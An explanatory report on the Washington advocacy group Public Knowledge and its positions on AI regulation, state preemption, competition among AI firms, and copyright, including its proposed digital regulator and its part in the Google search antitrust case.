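# Public Knowledge on artificial intelligence: regulation, competition and copyright

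## What is Public Knowledge, and how did it come to work on AI?

Public Knowledge is a non-profit advocacy group in Washington, DC, that works on technology, telecommunications and copyright policy. It says its mission is to promote free expression, an open internet and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. It wants Congress to create a specialised federal agency (the "digital regulator") to oversee digital platforms, including AI, and it supports stronger action against concentration in the AI industry. It also opposes any expansion of copyright to restrict the training of AI models, which learn patterns from large collections of existing works.

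The group is small, with 23 employees and $3.2 million in spending for 2023, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the form that US charities file with the IRS each year. Its staff lobby Congress, file comments with federal agencies, testify at hearings, publish posts and papers, and write briefs in lawsuits between other parties. For the fifteen months to March 2024, Public Knowledge lists six written submissions on AI to federal bodies, including comments to the Copyright Office, and its president's testimony to a Senate forum on privacy and liability.

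Gigi Sohn, David Bollier and Laurie Racine founded Public Knowledge in 2001, with early money from the Center for the Public Domain, a foundation concerned with the limits of intellectual property. Public tax data doesn't include the size of that first gift. The MacArthur Foundation's *Public Knowledge* page lists later funding of $500,000 in 2002 for work on intellectual property policy and its economics, and $1,425,000 in general support through two grants in 2004 and 2007.

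Sohn led the group until 2013, and under her its work centred on copyright and the powers of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. Her successor, Gene Kimmelman, came from the consumer movement and gave competition more weight. The change shows in the staff lists on ProPublica's *Public Knowledge* page, taken from tax filings, where the better-paid employees included a patent director in 2016 and a competition policy director by 2019. Chris Lewis took over in July 2019 after seven years at the group. He had been its chief lobbyist, according to Axios' *Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C* (2019), and had earlier worked in the FCC's legislative affairs office, according to Silicon Flatirons' speaker biography, *Chris Lewis*. His long experience of dealing with Congress matters because the group's main AI proposal needs a statute.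 The 2026 version of Public Knowledge's *Our Team* page still lists him in the post.

### The broadcast flag

An early case from the switch to digital television best explains how the group argues. Film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would share digital programmes over the internet, and they told the FCC that the most valuable programmes would then move from free television to pay services. In November 2003 the commission adopted the rule they wanted, which let broadcasters embed a short digital code, the "broadcast flag", in their signals. Every device made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts would have to recognise the code and limit redistribution of the programme. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, because the rule let broadcasters flag even material in the public domain. One of them, Michael Copps, later served on Public Knowledge's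 board for about a decade.

Nine library and consumer organisations, including Public Knowledge, challenged the rule, and Sohn was one of the lawyers on the briefs. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005). The challengers first had to show that the rule would hurt somebody. They did so with the example of a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose library helped a professor put short clips from a Univision show on a password-protected site for a Spanish course. Nobody disputed that this was lawful, and the flag would probably have stopped it. The studios' trade association replied that any harm would be the fault of device makers, not the FCC, an argument the court called "specious".

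On the main question, the FCC could point to no statute that let it regulate what people do with a programme after they have received it. It relied instead on "ancillary jurisdiction", an implied power to make rules in support of the duties that Congress has assigned to it. The subject of such a rule must fall within the commission's general authority over communication by wire and radio, and the rule must reasonably serve one of its assigned duties. Judge Harry Edwards, writing for a unanimous court, found that the flag rule failed the first requirement. The flag did nothing until the broadcast was over, and the FCC's general authority covers a television set only while the set is receiving, so the rules were "ancillary to nothing". The commission also asked the court to defer to its reading of the statute, as courts at that time often did, but the judges answered that an agency earns deference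 only where Congress has given it authority.

Public Knowledge won the case without a ruling on copyright, because the court never reached the challengers' argument that the rule conflicted with copyright law. In the group's statement that day, Sohn said the case was about "how far the FCC can go in its regulations without permission from Congress", and that the rule would have let Hollywood dictate the pace of consumer electronics. In its later work, the group again asks who has the legal power to decide, looks for a lawful use that a copyright measure would block, and treats rules about copying as rules about technology. Eddie Fritts, president of the broadcasters' association, warned in TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* that viewers might lose the best programmes on local television. He promised to seek a flag law from Congress, which never passed one.

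The precedent later hurt one of Public Knowledge's oldest campaigns, net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not discriminate between kinds of traffic. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit relied on the flag decision when it ruled against the FCC's attempt to stop Comcast, a cable company, from interfering with customers' file-sharing traffic. The judges held that general statements of policy by Congress do not by themselves give an agency the duties that ancillary power must serve. Together, the two rulings make a fair case for asking Congress to write an agency's powers into law in advance, which the group now does for digital platforms and AI.

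The last big copyright fight before AI was over two bills, SOPA and PIPA, which would have let courts order search engines, payment firms and others to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Public Knowledge opposed them, as did Google and many other internet companies. Congressional leaders shelved both bills after a day of website blackouts in January 2012.

### From a 2018 paper to an AI portfolio

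Public Knowledge turned to AI policy four years before ChatGPT. On 31 October 2018 it published "The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy" by Ryan Clough, then its general counsel, with funding from the Nielsen Foundation. Clough's starting point was that automated systems can misjudge anyone, but the record showed that they more often misjudged the less powerful, "who also have less recourse to do anything about it."

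Clough proposed a new federal authority with five tasks. It would help existing regulators with problems that recur across industries, such as bias and transparency. It would protect public values when the government buys and uses AI, and bring AI practitioners into the civil service. It would also find gaps in the law, for instance on liability, and coordinate American policy towards other countries. Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* (2018) stressed that the proposal was limited and did not include an overarching regulator or sweeping power to make rules. Congress would have to create the body, although a president could do some of the work by executive order. Axios also noted the likely objections that the plan would enlarge government and that politics could skew the new body's agenda. Public Knowledge answered that a shared pool of experts would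 save money because agencies would no longer duplicate one another's efforts.

Clough's five tasks do not include copyright or market power, unless one counts a warning against government agencies becoming locked in to a single AI vendor. Public Knowledge took up those subjects in its AI work with the arrival of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. The group had already spent two decades on copyright and several years on the power of large platforms. In March 2023 it published a post arguing that generative AI is not and should not be shielded by Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Two months later it published "Generative AI is Disruptive, But More Copyright Isn't the Answer", and in early 2024 a post on challenging "Big Tech in the Age of AI". By then the group was also filing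 comments on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

Public Knowledge's 2023 return to the IRS has no line for AI. The largest programme was copyright, at $942,240, followed by broadband at $663,539, so those budgets and general overheads presumably covered the AI work. No separate figure for AI spending is public.

By 2026, Public Knowledge listed "Trustworthy AI" as one of its eight issues. In two posts on its front page that year, it argued that preempting state AI laws (displacing them with federal law) is no substitute for a federal framework, and that weak remedies in the Google search case had given Google an advantage in AI. Remedies are the orders a court makes after finding an antitrust violation.

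Six staff members, all listed on the 2026 staff page, make most of the arguments in the following sections. Harold Feld, the senior vice president, is the main author of the case for a regulator. He works on telecommunications and digital consumer protection, and the conference biography *Harold Feld* credits him with the book *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*. John Bergmayer, the legal director, covers telecommunications, media, the internet and intellectual property, and argues the group's positions in court. Lisa Macpherson, the policy director, writes about platforms, disinformation and the news.

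Two senior policy counsel, Meredith Rose and Nicholas Garcia, work on both copyright and AI. Rose also works on licensing, fan works and intermediary liability, according to the Copyright Society's *Meredith Rose* page, while Garcia concentrates on emerging technology. Nat Purser came to AI from broadband and spectrum policy. Public Knowledge added AI to her work on Capitol Hill when it promoted her to senior policy advocate, citing its "growing AI portfolio."

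### Who pays for it

Charitable foundations supply most of Public Knowledge's revenue, according to its funding page, which groups donors by the size of their gifts. The Ford Foundation is the steadiest large donor. It awarded $3,675,000 for 2017 to 2021, under the title *General support to promote freedom of expression, an open Internet*, and in April 2025 approved another $900,000 to run until March 2027.

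Companies with a direct stake in AI policy also fund the group. On the 2024 list, the latest available when last checked, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each appear in the band for gifts of at least $100,000 but less than $300,000. Amazon appears in the band that starts at $25,000. The first four therefore gave between $400,000 and $1.2 million in total. Tax data on ProPublica show that the group's total revenue that year was $2.88 million, so those four companies supplied at least 14 per cent or so, and possibly much more. A single year's revenue can mislead, however, because a charity may book a multi-year grant in one year. The group's revenue jumped to $5.6 million in 2017, the year of the big Ford grant, and fell to $2.2 million in 2018. In 2024 the group spent $3.65 million, well over its income, and ended the year with $5.1 million in net assets.

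Public Knowledge's 2024 list of donors also includes some on the other side of its disputes. Netflix gave at least $100,000, while Disney and the Writers Guild of America West gave smaller sums. So did DuckDuckGo and Yelp, which have long complained about Google's power in search.

The best-known attack on the group's independence is a 2017 op-ed by Jonathan Taplin, a media scholar at the University of Southern California, available from Consumer Watchdog as *Google’s Disturbing Influence Over Think Tanks*. He wrote it after New America, a think tank that Google helped to fund, dismissed Barry Lynn, a critic of Google. Taplin pointed out that a lawsuit by the software company Oracle had forced Google to disclose its support for Public Knowledge and others, and he advised readers to take the advocacy of such groups "with a grain of salt". His only evidence about Public Knowledge was that Google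 had funded it. New America's president told Fortune (2017) that the claim of Google's involvement in Lynn's dismissal was "absolutely false". Critics on the right object to different donors. InfluenceWatch, which profiles advocacy groups, stresses Public Knowledge's funding from "left-progressive" foundations, especially Ford.

Public Knowledge responds that its funding is diverse, that some supporters disagree with its policies, and that no single corporation may give more than 10 per cent of its annual budget. Based on 2024 spending, that limit would be about $365,000. It applies to each company rather than to the industry, so five AI developers could in principle supply half the budget. There are also personal ties to Microsoft. Frank Torres, a Microsoft policy official, was on the board until about 2022, and Vickie Robinson, a current director, was running Microsoft's Airband broadband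 programme in 2023.

Public Knowledge's conduct is better evidence of its independence than the cap. It has backed the government's search case against Google and called for Google to sell its Chrome browser, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google buys its positions. In early 2026, when Google asked for a pause in the remedies, Public Knowledge published a post urging the court to refuse. Its record on copyright is less convincing evidence, because its view of AI training suits Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI very well. But the group was fighting broad copyright claims in 2003, more than a decade before OpenAI existed, so the money can hardly have created that view.

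Money can also influence which subjects a group takes up, which is much harder to check because a donor list cannot show campaigns that were never started. Jake Goldenfein and Monique Mann studied technology money in digital rights groups generally. According to the abstract in barnoldlaw's *Cooption* (2022), such groups help shape which parts of technology companies' business are considered for regulation at all. Public Knowledge's donor list also gives bands instead of amounts and does not show what conditions, if any, came with a gift. Three of the 2024 entries read only "Anonymous Donor", including one in the top band.

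## Who does it think should regulate AI, and how?

Public Knowledge wants a digital regulator with expert staff, continuing authority over platforms and most of the new powers needed to regulate AI. Existing agencies would keep enforcing the law in their own fields. The plan predates the generative AI boom and grew out of Harold Feld's work on how the United States came to regulate telephones and broadcasting.

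### Feld's case for a regulator

The fullest statement of the plan is Feld's *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019), which has a foreword by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC. People were arguing separately about competition, content moderation, consumer protection and law enforcement online, and Feld wanted a single framework for all four. The book's summary on Platform.coop compares platforms to the telephone and radio, which raised many of the same problems. Congress created a specialised regulator to deal with those, and Feld thought platforms needed one too.

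A sector regulator needs a definition of its sector. On his blog, Wetmachine, Feld complained that most legislative efforts focused only on Google, Facebook, Amazon and perhaps Apple, though the sector also includes the smallest services. He would apply basic consumer protection to services of every size. The question-and-answer sheet for Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* explains that people feel no better when a small company cheats them than when a large one does.

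Other rules would bind only dominant companies, because a large firm can do damage with conduct that would be harmless from a small one. Antitrust enforcers usually judge dominance by a company's share of a defined market, but the market is hard to define when one service sells advertising, carries private messages and distributes news. In the Benton Institute's *Cost of Exclusion as a Proxy for Dominance in Digital Platform Regulation*, Feld proposed measuring the "cost of exclusion" instead, which is what a person or business loses without access to the platform. A retailer might lose most of its sales if Amazon banned it, yet hardly notice a ban from a small craft site. The greater this loss, the stronger the case for special duties. A regulator would still have to decide whose loss to count, since the same ban can ruin one seller and barely affect another.

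### The Digital Platform Commission Act

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022. Public Knowledge praised the bill and said that it drew on Feld's book and on lobbying by the group's current and former presidents. Bennet and Senator Peter Welch introduced a new version in May 2023. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2023), it would create a five-member commission that could hold hearings, carry out investigations and designate the most important platforms for extra duties. Bennet's office argues that the FTC and the Justice Department lack the expert staff for the job, cover the whole economy and have acted only after the damage was done.

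The bill's coverage of AI grew between the two versions. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) defines an "algorithmic process" as one that determines how a platform presents information, such as posts and search results. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the office's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023) extended the term to computation that makes a decision or generates content. The bill is still about platforms, and a firm that sells AI software privately to employers may not count as one. Congress had not enacted the bill when this was last checked.

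Feld and Lisa Macpherson returned to the design in April 2025 in "Building the Digital Platform Commission". They considered an independent commission, an executive agency and a standards body, and recommended the commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025). It would cover generative AI. The main sheet of Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* lists the proposed powers. The agency would make binding rules, require audits of algorithms for discrimination and for hidden favouritism towards a platform's own products, and set transparency standards. It would regulate the safety of AI platforms and advise other agencies on AI in their fields. It would also write guidelines on content moderation "consistent with the First Amendment", a power in some tension with the group's later arguments.

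### How the work would divide

Public Knowledge has not always been clear on whether AI needs its own agency. Its *Submission for the Hearing Record* (2023), a letter to a Senate subcommittee in May of that year, placed a new AI authority inside the platform regulator. Four weeks later, in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2023) called an AI regulator and a platform regulator distinct ideas, though he thought one agency might sensibly do both jobs. He was writing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms policy and had asked how to hold AI systems to account. Garcia asked for a regulator that could make rules for private AI companies and enforce them, whereas the body the group proposed in 2018 would mostly have coordinated other agencies.

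Garcia first argued that audits and certificates achieve little unless the law backs them. He said government should help write the tests so that companies cannot shape them to suit themselves, and regulators should be able to examine a model even when its owner claims trade secrets. He advised against fixing particular methods in advance because they go out of date. His example was prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a chatbot reads, which had only recently become a concern. Agencies that already oversee jobs, housing and credit would handle harms in their own fields, while the AI regulator would supply expertise, set standards for the government's own systems and cover what no other agency did.

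Suppose a hospital chain buys software to rank job applicants. The vendor built it on another company's general-purpose model and trained it further on ten years of the chain's hiring records, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, would take the lead because, in Garcia's view, discrimination by software is still discrimination. If the vendor had advertised the tool as free of bias, the FTC could pursue the false claim. The AI regulator could inspect the software, set a standard for testing such tools and find out whether landlords and lenders were using products with the same fault.

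Garcia would assign liability to whoever caused the harm, whether that was the data supplier, the developer of the underlying model, the company that deployed it, or the end user. The hospital chain supplied the slanted records and used the tool, but the vendor trained on those records without checking them. Garcia concedes that the source of a fault can be hard to identify even when the harm is clear, and he offers no rule for dividing the blame.

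If the vendor had also gathered personal details from the web, applicants would have no way of knowing, and Garcia argues that they could not get a mistake corrected unless the whole model were deleted. American law in 2023 put very few limits on such use of personal data, so he wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law alongside the new regulator. Public Knowledge would let the agency police privacy on platforms but not in the rest of the economy.

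The plan depends heavily on existing agencies being willing to act. In 2023 Garcia could cite recent AI guidance from the EEOC and the housing and consumer finance agencies. But the hospital's tool discriminates unintentionally, through its effects, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

### Capture, overlap and political control

A regulator that deals with a single industry may end up serving it. Garcia counted the support of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as a point in favour of an AI agency, but a sceptic could equally see it as a warning. (In the Google statement he quotes, the company asks for sound policy and does not mention an agency.) Public Knowledge argues against giving the job to the FCC partly because the FCC might favour the networks it has traditionally regulated. A new commission could come to favour the platforms just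 as much. As a safeguard, the group says Congress should leave the FTC and the states with all their present powers, so that a weak or captured agency could not stop them from acting.

That safeguard makes some overlap with the FTC unavoidable. Public Knowledge calls the two roles complementary because an antitrust case takes years and binds only the parties, while a rule binds every platform. This is a fair answer, but it weakens another of the group's arguments. *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap*, the group's announcement of an event on the 2025 paper, promised greater efficiency from one "cop on the beat" in place of several federal agencies. If every existing enforcer keeps its powers, companies will answer to one more agency than they do now.

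The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2021) doubts that platforms are a single sector. He argues that regulation suits airlines, electricity and telecoms because companies in each of those industries share a technology and have similar relationships with their markets, while the big platforms have little in common. Public Knowledge replies that its proposed agency would treat a shop such as Etsy differently from a social network or ChatGPT. But the comparison with telephones becomes less useful as the rules differ more between services, and AI makes those services more varied.

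The danger of political control became much greater on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 without giving a cause, and the court upheld the dismissal six to three, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on US Supreme Court Trump v Slaughter Ruling* (2026) warned that consumer agencies could become "political pawns".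 Public Knowledge does not seem to have responded publicly to the ruling.

The decision removes much of the reason to prefer an independent commission to an executive agency, as Feld and Macpherson did fourteen months earlier. Congress could still create a five-member commission, but a president could presumably dismiss its members. The remaining protections are a tightly written statute, the courts and other enforcers, especially the states.

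### One federal standard, but from Congress

Public Knowledge has shifted somewhat on state regulation of AI. Its question-and-answer sheet says flatly that Congress should avoid preempting state regulators. In November 2025, after a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked, Public Knowledge said it could agree with the president's wish for "one Federal Standard", but that only Congress could enact one. The draft would have set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and withheld some federal broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. Nat Purser accused the White House of having "invented authorities" instead of working with Congress.

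President Trump signed an order on 11 December, three weeks after the leak (DLA Piper, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*, 2025). The final text recognised that some state laws, such as those on children's safety online, should survive (4A's, *White House Issues Executive Order on State AI Law Preemption*, 2025). In March 2026 the White House followed it with a framework that urged Congress to preempt state laws, create no new regulatory body and shield developers from liability (MacCleery, *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, 2026). Public Knowledge's own programme calls for nearly the opposite of the first two requests.

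Purser (2026) stated the group's position most precisely that month in *Preemption Isn’t Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI*. She accepted that differing state laws can make compliance difficult. But she argued that preemption serves the public only where Congress provides strong federal protection on the same issue, and that it should proceed issue by issue. History largely supports her position, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually displace state law without replacing it with a federal rule.

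An order that cannot preempt state law can still have an effect. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts how the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's first AI act. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later a court blocked the law. Colorado's legislature replaced it with a narrower law, which from January 2027 will cover automated tools that influence important decisions on jobs, housing, credit and health care. Under the new law, the hypothetical hospital chain would have to notify applicants, and the vendor would have to supply documentation.

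On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more serious proposal for comment, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Supporters of preemption had argued in January, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), that a temporary pause would give companies a single, predictable standard while Congress worked out a lasting one.

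Consumer groups rejected the draft. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), J.B. Branch objected that states would lose their powers immediately, in exchange for federal safeguards that a divided Congress might never pass. In *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America predicted a "weak and convoluted regulatory state". Both groups signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from more than a hundred organisations and a few state legislators. Public Knowledge is not listed as a signatory, and it does not seem to have taken a public position on the draft.

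The letter mainly objects to the line between developing a model, which states could not regulate, and deploying it, which they could. It says the line does not hold in practice because a developer can prevent dangerous behaviour only by changing how it trains the model. That goes too far, since a bank can obey a ban on biased lending by dropping a biased model, even if the developer does not change how it trains the model. The letter argues more convincingly that companies would fight over the line in court, and that a state attorney general with a small budget might not bring a case at all.

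The letter also demands that Congress first offer stronger protection in each area where it would erase state law, which is close to Purser's condition. Her test would give a mixed result for the draft bill. The bill contains federal transparency duties for the largest developers and rules on audits, so it offers something in exchange for state laws on those subjects. Public Citizen found nothing in it on discrimination in hiring or housing, or on AI companions, so her test would leave state laws in those areas in place.

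### Who decides what is accurate?

The December order also told the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI outputs. In its proposed statement of 7 July 2026, the FTC argued that AI companies have led consumers to expect the best possible output, so a company that steers its model towards an unexpected ideological aim is likely to deceive them unless it displays a prominent disclaimer. The FTC added that federal law would override any state law that required such deception, and it named Colorado's. On 31 July, Public Knowledge and two digital rights groups, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), used *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) to ask the FTC to withdraw the statement.

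The three groups also object on technical grounds that there is no neutral version of a chatbot for the FTC to restore. A language model first learns statistical patterns in text. Developers must then train it further to make it useful, partly on people's judgements about which answers are better, and every stage involves choices. The groups deny that the behaviour of the whole model can be called accurate, any more than a search engine's ranking can. Accuracy does have a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease, because people can check it against known cases, and a single statement by a chatbot can also be right or wrong.

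The First Amendment protects those choices if they express a view. The filing relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression. Whether that covers a model's output is less settled than the filing suggests. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses anything when it leaves such choices to AI. The groups' best comparison is with newspapers, since few people would accept a federal agency telling a paper to change its editorial line or print a notice confessing to bias.

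The filing's argument about the FTC's powers is stronger. A policy statement has no force of law, and the statute the FTC enforces forbids unfair or deceptive practices but doesn't give the agency control over the design of AI. The groups cite *Comcast v. FCC*, the 2010 decision that policy statements do not give an agency power. That decision was a defeat for Public Knowledge, which had filed, with another group, the complaint that led the FCC to act against Comcast.

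The three groups suggest disclosing facts instead of using the FTC's disclaimer. One option is a standard "model card", a kind of nutrition label with technical information about a model. Another is publishing the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before a user types anything. Those instructions already exist, so publishing them would not require a company to profess any belief. The filing cites a 2026 study in which 89 per cent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. The groups think benchmark scores are still too unreliable to make compulsory, though they could serve as evidence for claims a company already makes in its advertising.

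Public Knowledge wants a strong regulator but would deny government the power to judge accuracy. For much of its programme, these positions are compatible. A rule against biased hiring governs a decision about a person, a privacy law governs the handling of data, and a deception case involves comparing an advertisement with the product. None of these requires an official to decide what a chatbot should say about politics. The group's demand for a new statute is also consistent with its complaint that the FTC is acting without one.

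Other parts of the programme are hard to reconcile with the 2026 filing. Garcia, who signed it, had asked in 2023 for federal leadership on "regular accuracy testing" and for audits that measured AI against goals of diversity, equity and inclusion. Such an audit makes sense for a hiring tool, but for a general chatbot it would favour one side of a political dispute, which is what the group accuses the FTC of doing in the filing. The proposed guidelines on content moderation have the same problem, because *Moody* protects moderation choices most directly. The group also says in the filing that no administration should control a federal standard of truth. After *Slaughter*, the head of a digital regulator would also answer to the president, so the group has good reason to ask Congress to bar the agency from judging lawful speech.

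### Its place in the safety debate

The harms that Public Knowledge names most often are discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation and concentrated power. It also supports technical work on AI safety. Its response to the White House plan of July 2025, *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, praised the plan's support for evaluating AI systems and for research on interpretability (how a model works inside) and control (how to keep it within limits), but was otherwise hostile. Garcia called the plan "action without vision or direction" and its deregulation a handout to powerful technology companies. He thought the real constraints on innovation were access to data, computing power and talent, which the plan did little to address.

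Public Knowledge disagrees with some safety advocates about openness. In 2024 a coalition of public-interest groups published a "shadow report" on AI policy with eleven issues for Congress, and Public Knowledge proposed openness as a twelfth. It argued that open-source and public-interest research had been the main source of information about AI's risks. Those most worried about dangerous capabilities reply that a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it.

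The group also does not treat slower development as an aim in itself. Garcia told the NTIA that regulation should realise AI's potential without "overburdening its development", though he was open to independent audits before a system is released. The *Digital Regulator Proposal* would put the agency in charge of the safety of AI platforms, but it does not define an unsafe model or limit how capable a model may become.

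## How would it keep a few companies from controlling AI?

A company needs computing power, data and skilled researchers to build a large AI model. Public Knowledge fears that the firms that already have plenty of these will decide who else can compete. Garcia and three colleagues made this argument in July 2023, in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They wrote that a new technology sometimes lets newcomers overtake dominant companies, but that the big platforms had survived the last such change, the move to mobile phones. The platforms did so by buying other firms, forming partnerships and using power in one market to gain it in another, and sometimes by competing well.

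Cloud computing gives them one way to do the same with AI. Most AI developers rent their computing power, and three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity, according to Brookings. All three are also trying to lead in AI, so a start-up may have to rent from a competitor. Garcia and his colleagues worried that a cloud provider might refuse to sell a start-up computing power at any price unless the start-up gave it a stake.

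Search gives Google an advantage in data. Google uses the same crawler, a program that visits websites and copies what it finds, for both its search engine and its AI. According to figures from the internet company Cloudflare, cited in Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*, Google sees 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI and 4.8 times as much as Microsoft. Public Knowledge says this is because publishers cannot block Google's AI collection without also disappearing from search. That is slightly overstated, because since 2023 Google has let sites opt out of having their pages used to train Gemini, its main AI model, without leaving search. But that setting did not cover the AI answers at the top of search results, which worry publishers most.

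Public Knowledge says less about researchers, and its proposals mostly concern computing power, data and access to users. Its *2025 Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Comments* (2025) again focused on competition and offered the White House several priorities for a "competitive and innovative AI industry".

Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers raise several of these worries at once. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about their partnerships, using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Microsoft had reportedly pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, while Amazon and Alphabet had committed $4 billion and $2 billion to Anthropic, according to Tech Brew (2024). Such deals can give a large firm influence over a potential rival without the review that a merger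 would bring. Public Knowledge welcomed the inquiry. Its policy counsel Elise Phillips said that incumbents with "large troves of user data" and their own cloud infrastructure raised questions about whether the market was ready for healthy competition.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told TechTarget that the FTC was also warning start-ups not to work with big technology companies. That would hurt start-ups, since few other investors can pay for computing on this scale. When FTC staff published their findings in January 2025, commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from a section on the partnerships' possible effects, which he considered speculative. Most of the harms were indeed still hypothetical. Anthropic's deals suggest that a sought-after developer can take money from two rival cloud companies and so depend less on either, though a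 weaker start-up may not have that choice.

### The Google search case

The evidence on search is much better because a court spent years examining how Google kept its lead. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine on their products. Its market share rose from nearly 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020.

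Public Knowledge cites two experiments in the court record. In one, people received a small payment to use Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and a third of them kept it afterwards. This suggests that defaults stop some people from finding alternatives they would like. In the other, an internal test in 2020, Google made its own search results much worse for about three months, and its revenue fell by less than 1 per cent. Google has less reason to improve its search results if it loses so little revenue when they get worse.

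Public Knowledge wanted a far more drastic remedy than Mehta ordered in September 2025. It set out its demands in *Remedies Framework in U.S. v. Google LLC (2020)* (2025) and in its response to the ruling, *Google Search Remedies*.

| Subject | What Public Knowledge wanted | What Mehta ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser and Android phone software | Google sells both | Google keeps both |
| Default placement | No default agreements or payments | No exclusive deals, but payments may continue |
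| Search data | Continuing access for rivals | One copy of certain index data, plus some data on how users behave |
| Search results and text ads | Rivals can buy them on fair terms | Rivals can buy them, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Technical committee | Full power to audit Google | Power to monitor compliance, for six years |

Mehta thought the government had "overreached" in seeking the sale of Chrome and Android, because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints. Public Knowledge called this his biggest mistake, since both products bring users to Google Search. Mehta accepted that banning the payments would open up the market, but he feared the damage to the companies that received them. Mozilla had testified that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business, and phone makers had warned of higher prices. Public Knowledge conceded that Mozilla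 needs the payments but said that Apple and Samsung hardly do. It saw no legal basis for letting a monopolist continue just because it shares the proceeds. Its complaint about data was less fair, because it described what Google must share as a frozen snapshot of the index and left out the user data that the order also covers.

Although no witness at the first trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, the first witness at the remedies hearing treated it as central. Mehta therefore wanted to stop Google's dominance from spreading, and he extended the ban on exclusive deals to the Gemini app. But AI also made him more cautious about the rest of the ruling, and he admitted that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte". He found the AI market "highly competitive", and wrote that Google's models had no distinct advantage in factuality or on other technical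 benchmarks, according to Tech Policy Press. He was impressed by the money flowing to AI companies, which he thought were better placed to challenge Google than earlier rivals had been.

Public Knowledge thinks the prediction has already proved wrong, and in 2026 it published the article "The Google Search Remedies Are Already Failing". The group had presented much of the evidence when it opposed Google's request to pause most of the remedies during the appeal. At the time of the remedies trial, OpenAI had about 85 per cent of American users and Gemini had 7 per cent, so the market was still open. Google then signed deals to put Gemini on Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo devices. In January 2026 it announced that Gemini would also become the basis for Apple's voice assistant, Siri, which could bring Gemini to 2.5 billion devices.

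Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, but Public Knowledge argues that this is in effect a small discount on the far larger sum Google still pays Apple for the search default. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) puts the search payments at an estimated $20 billion a year. No other AI company has such a relationship with Apple. But this shows only that Google could have used the search money to win the contract, and Apple may have preferred Gemini. Mehta's order forbids exclusive deals for the Gemini app but does not stop Google from selling a good model to Apple.

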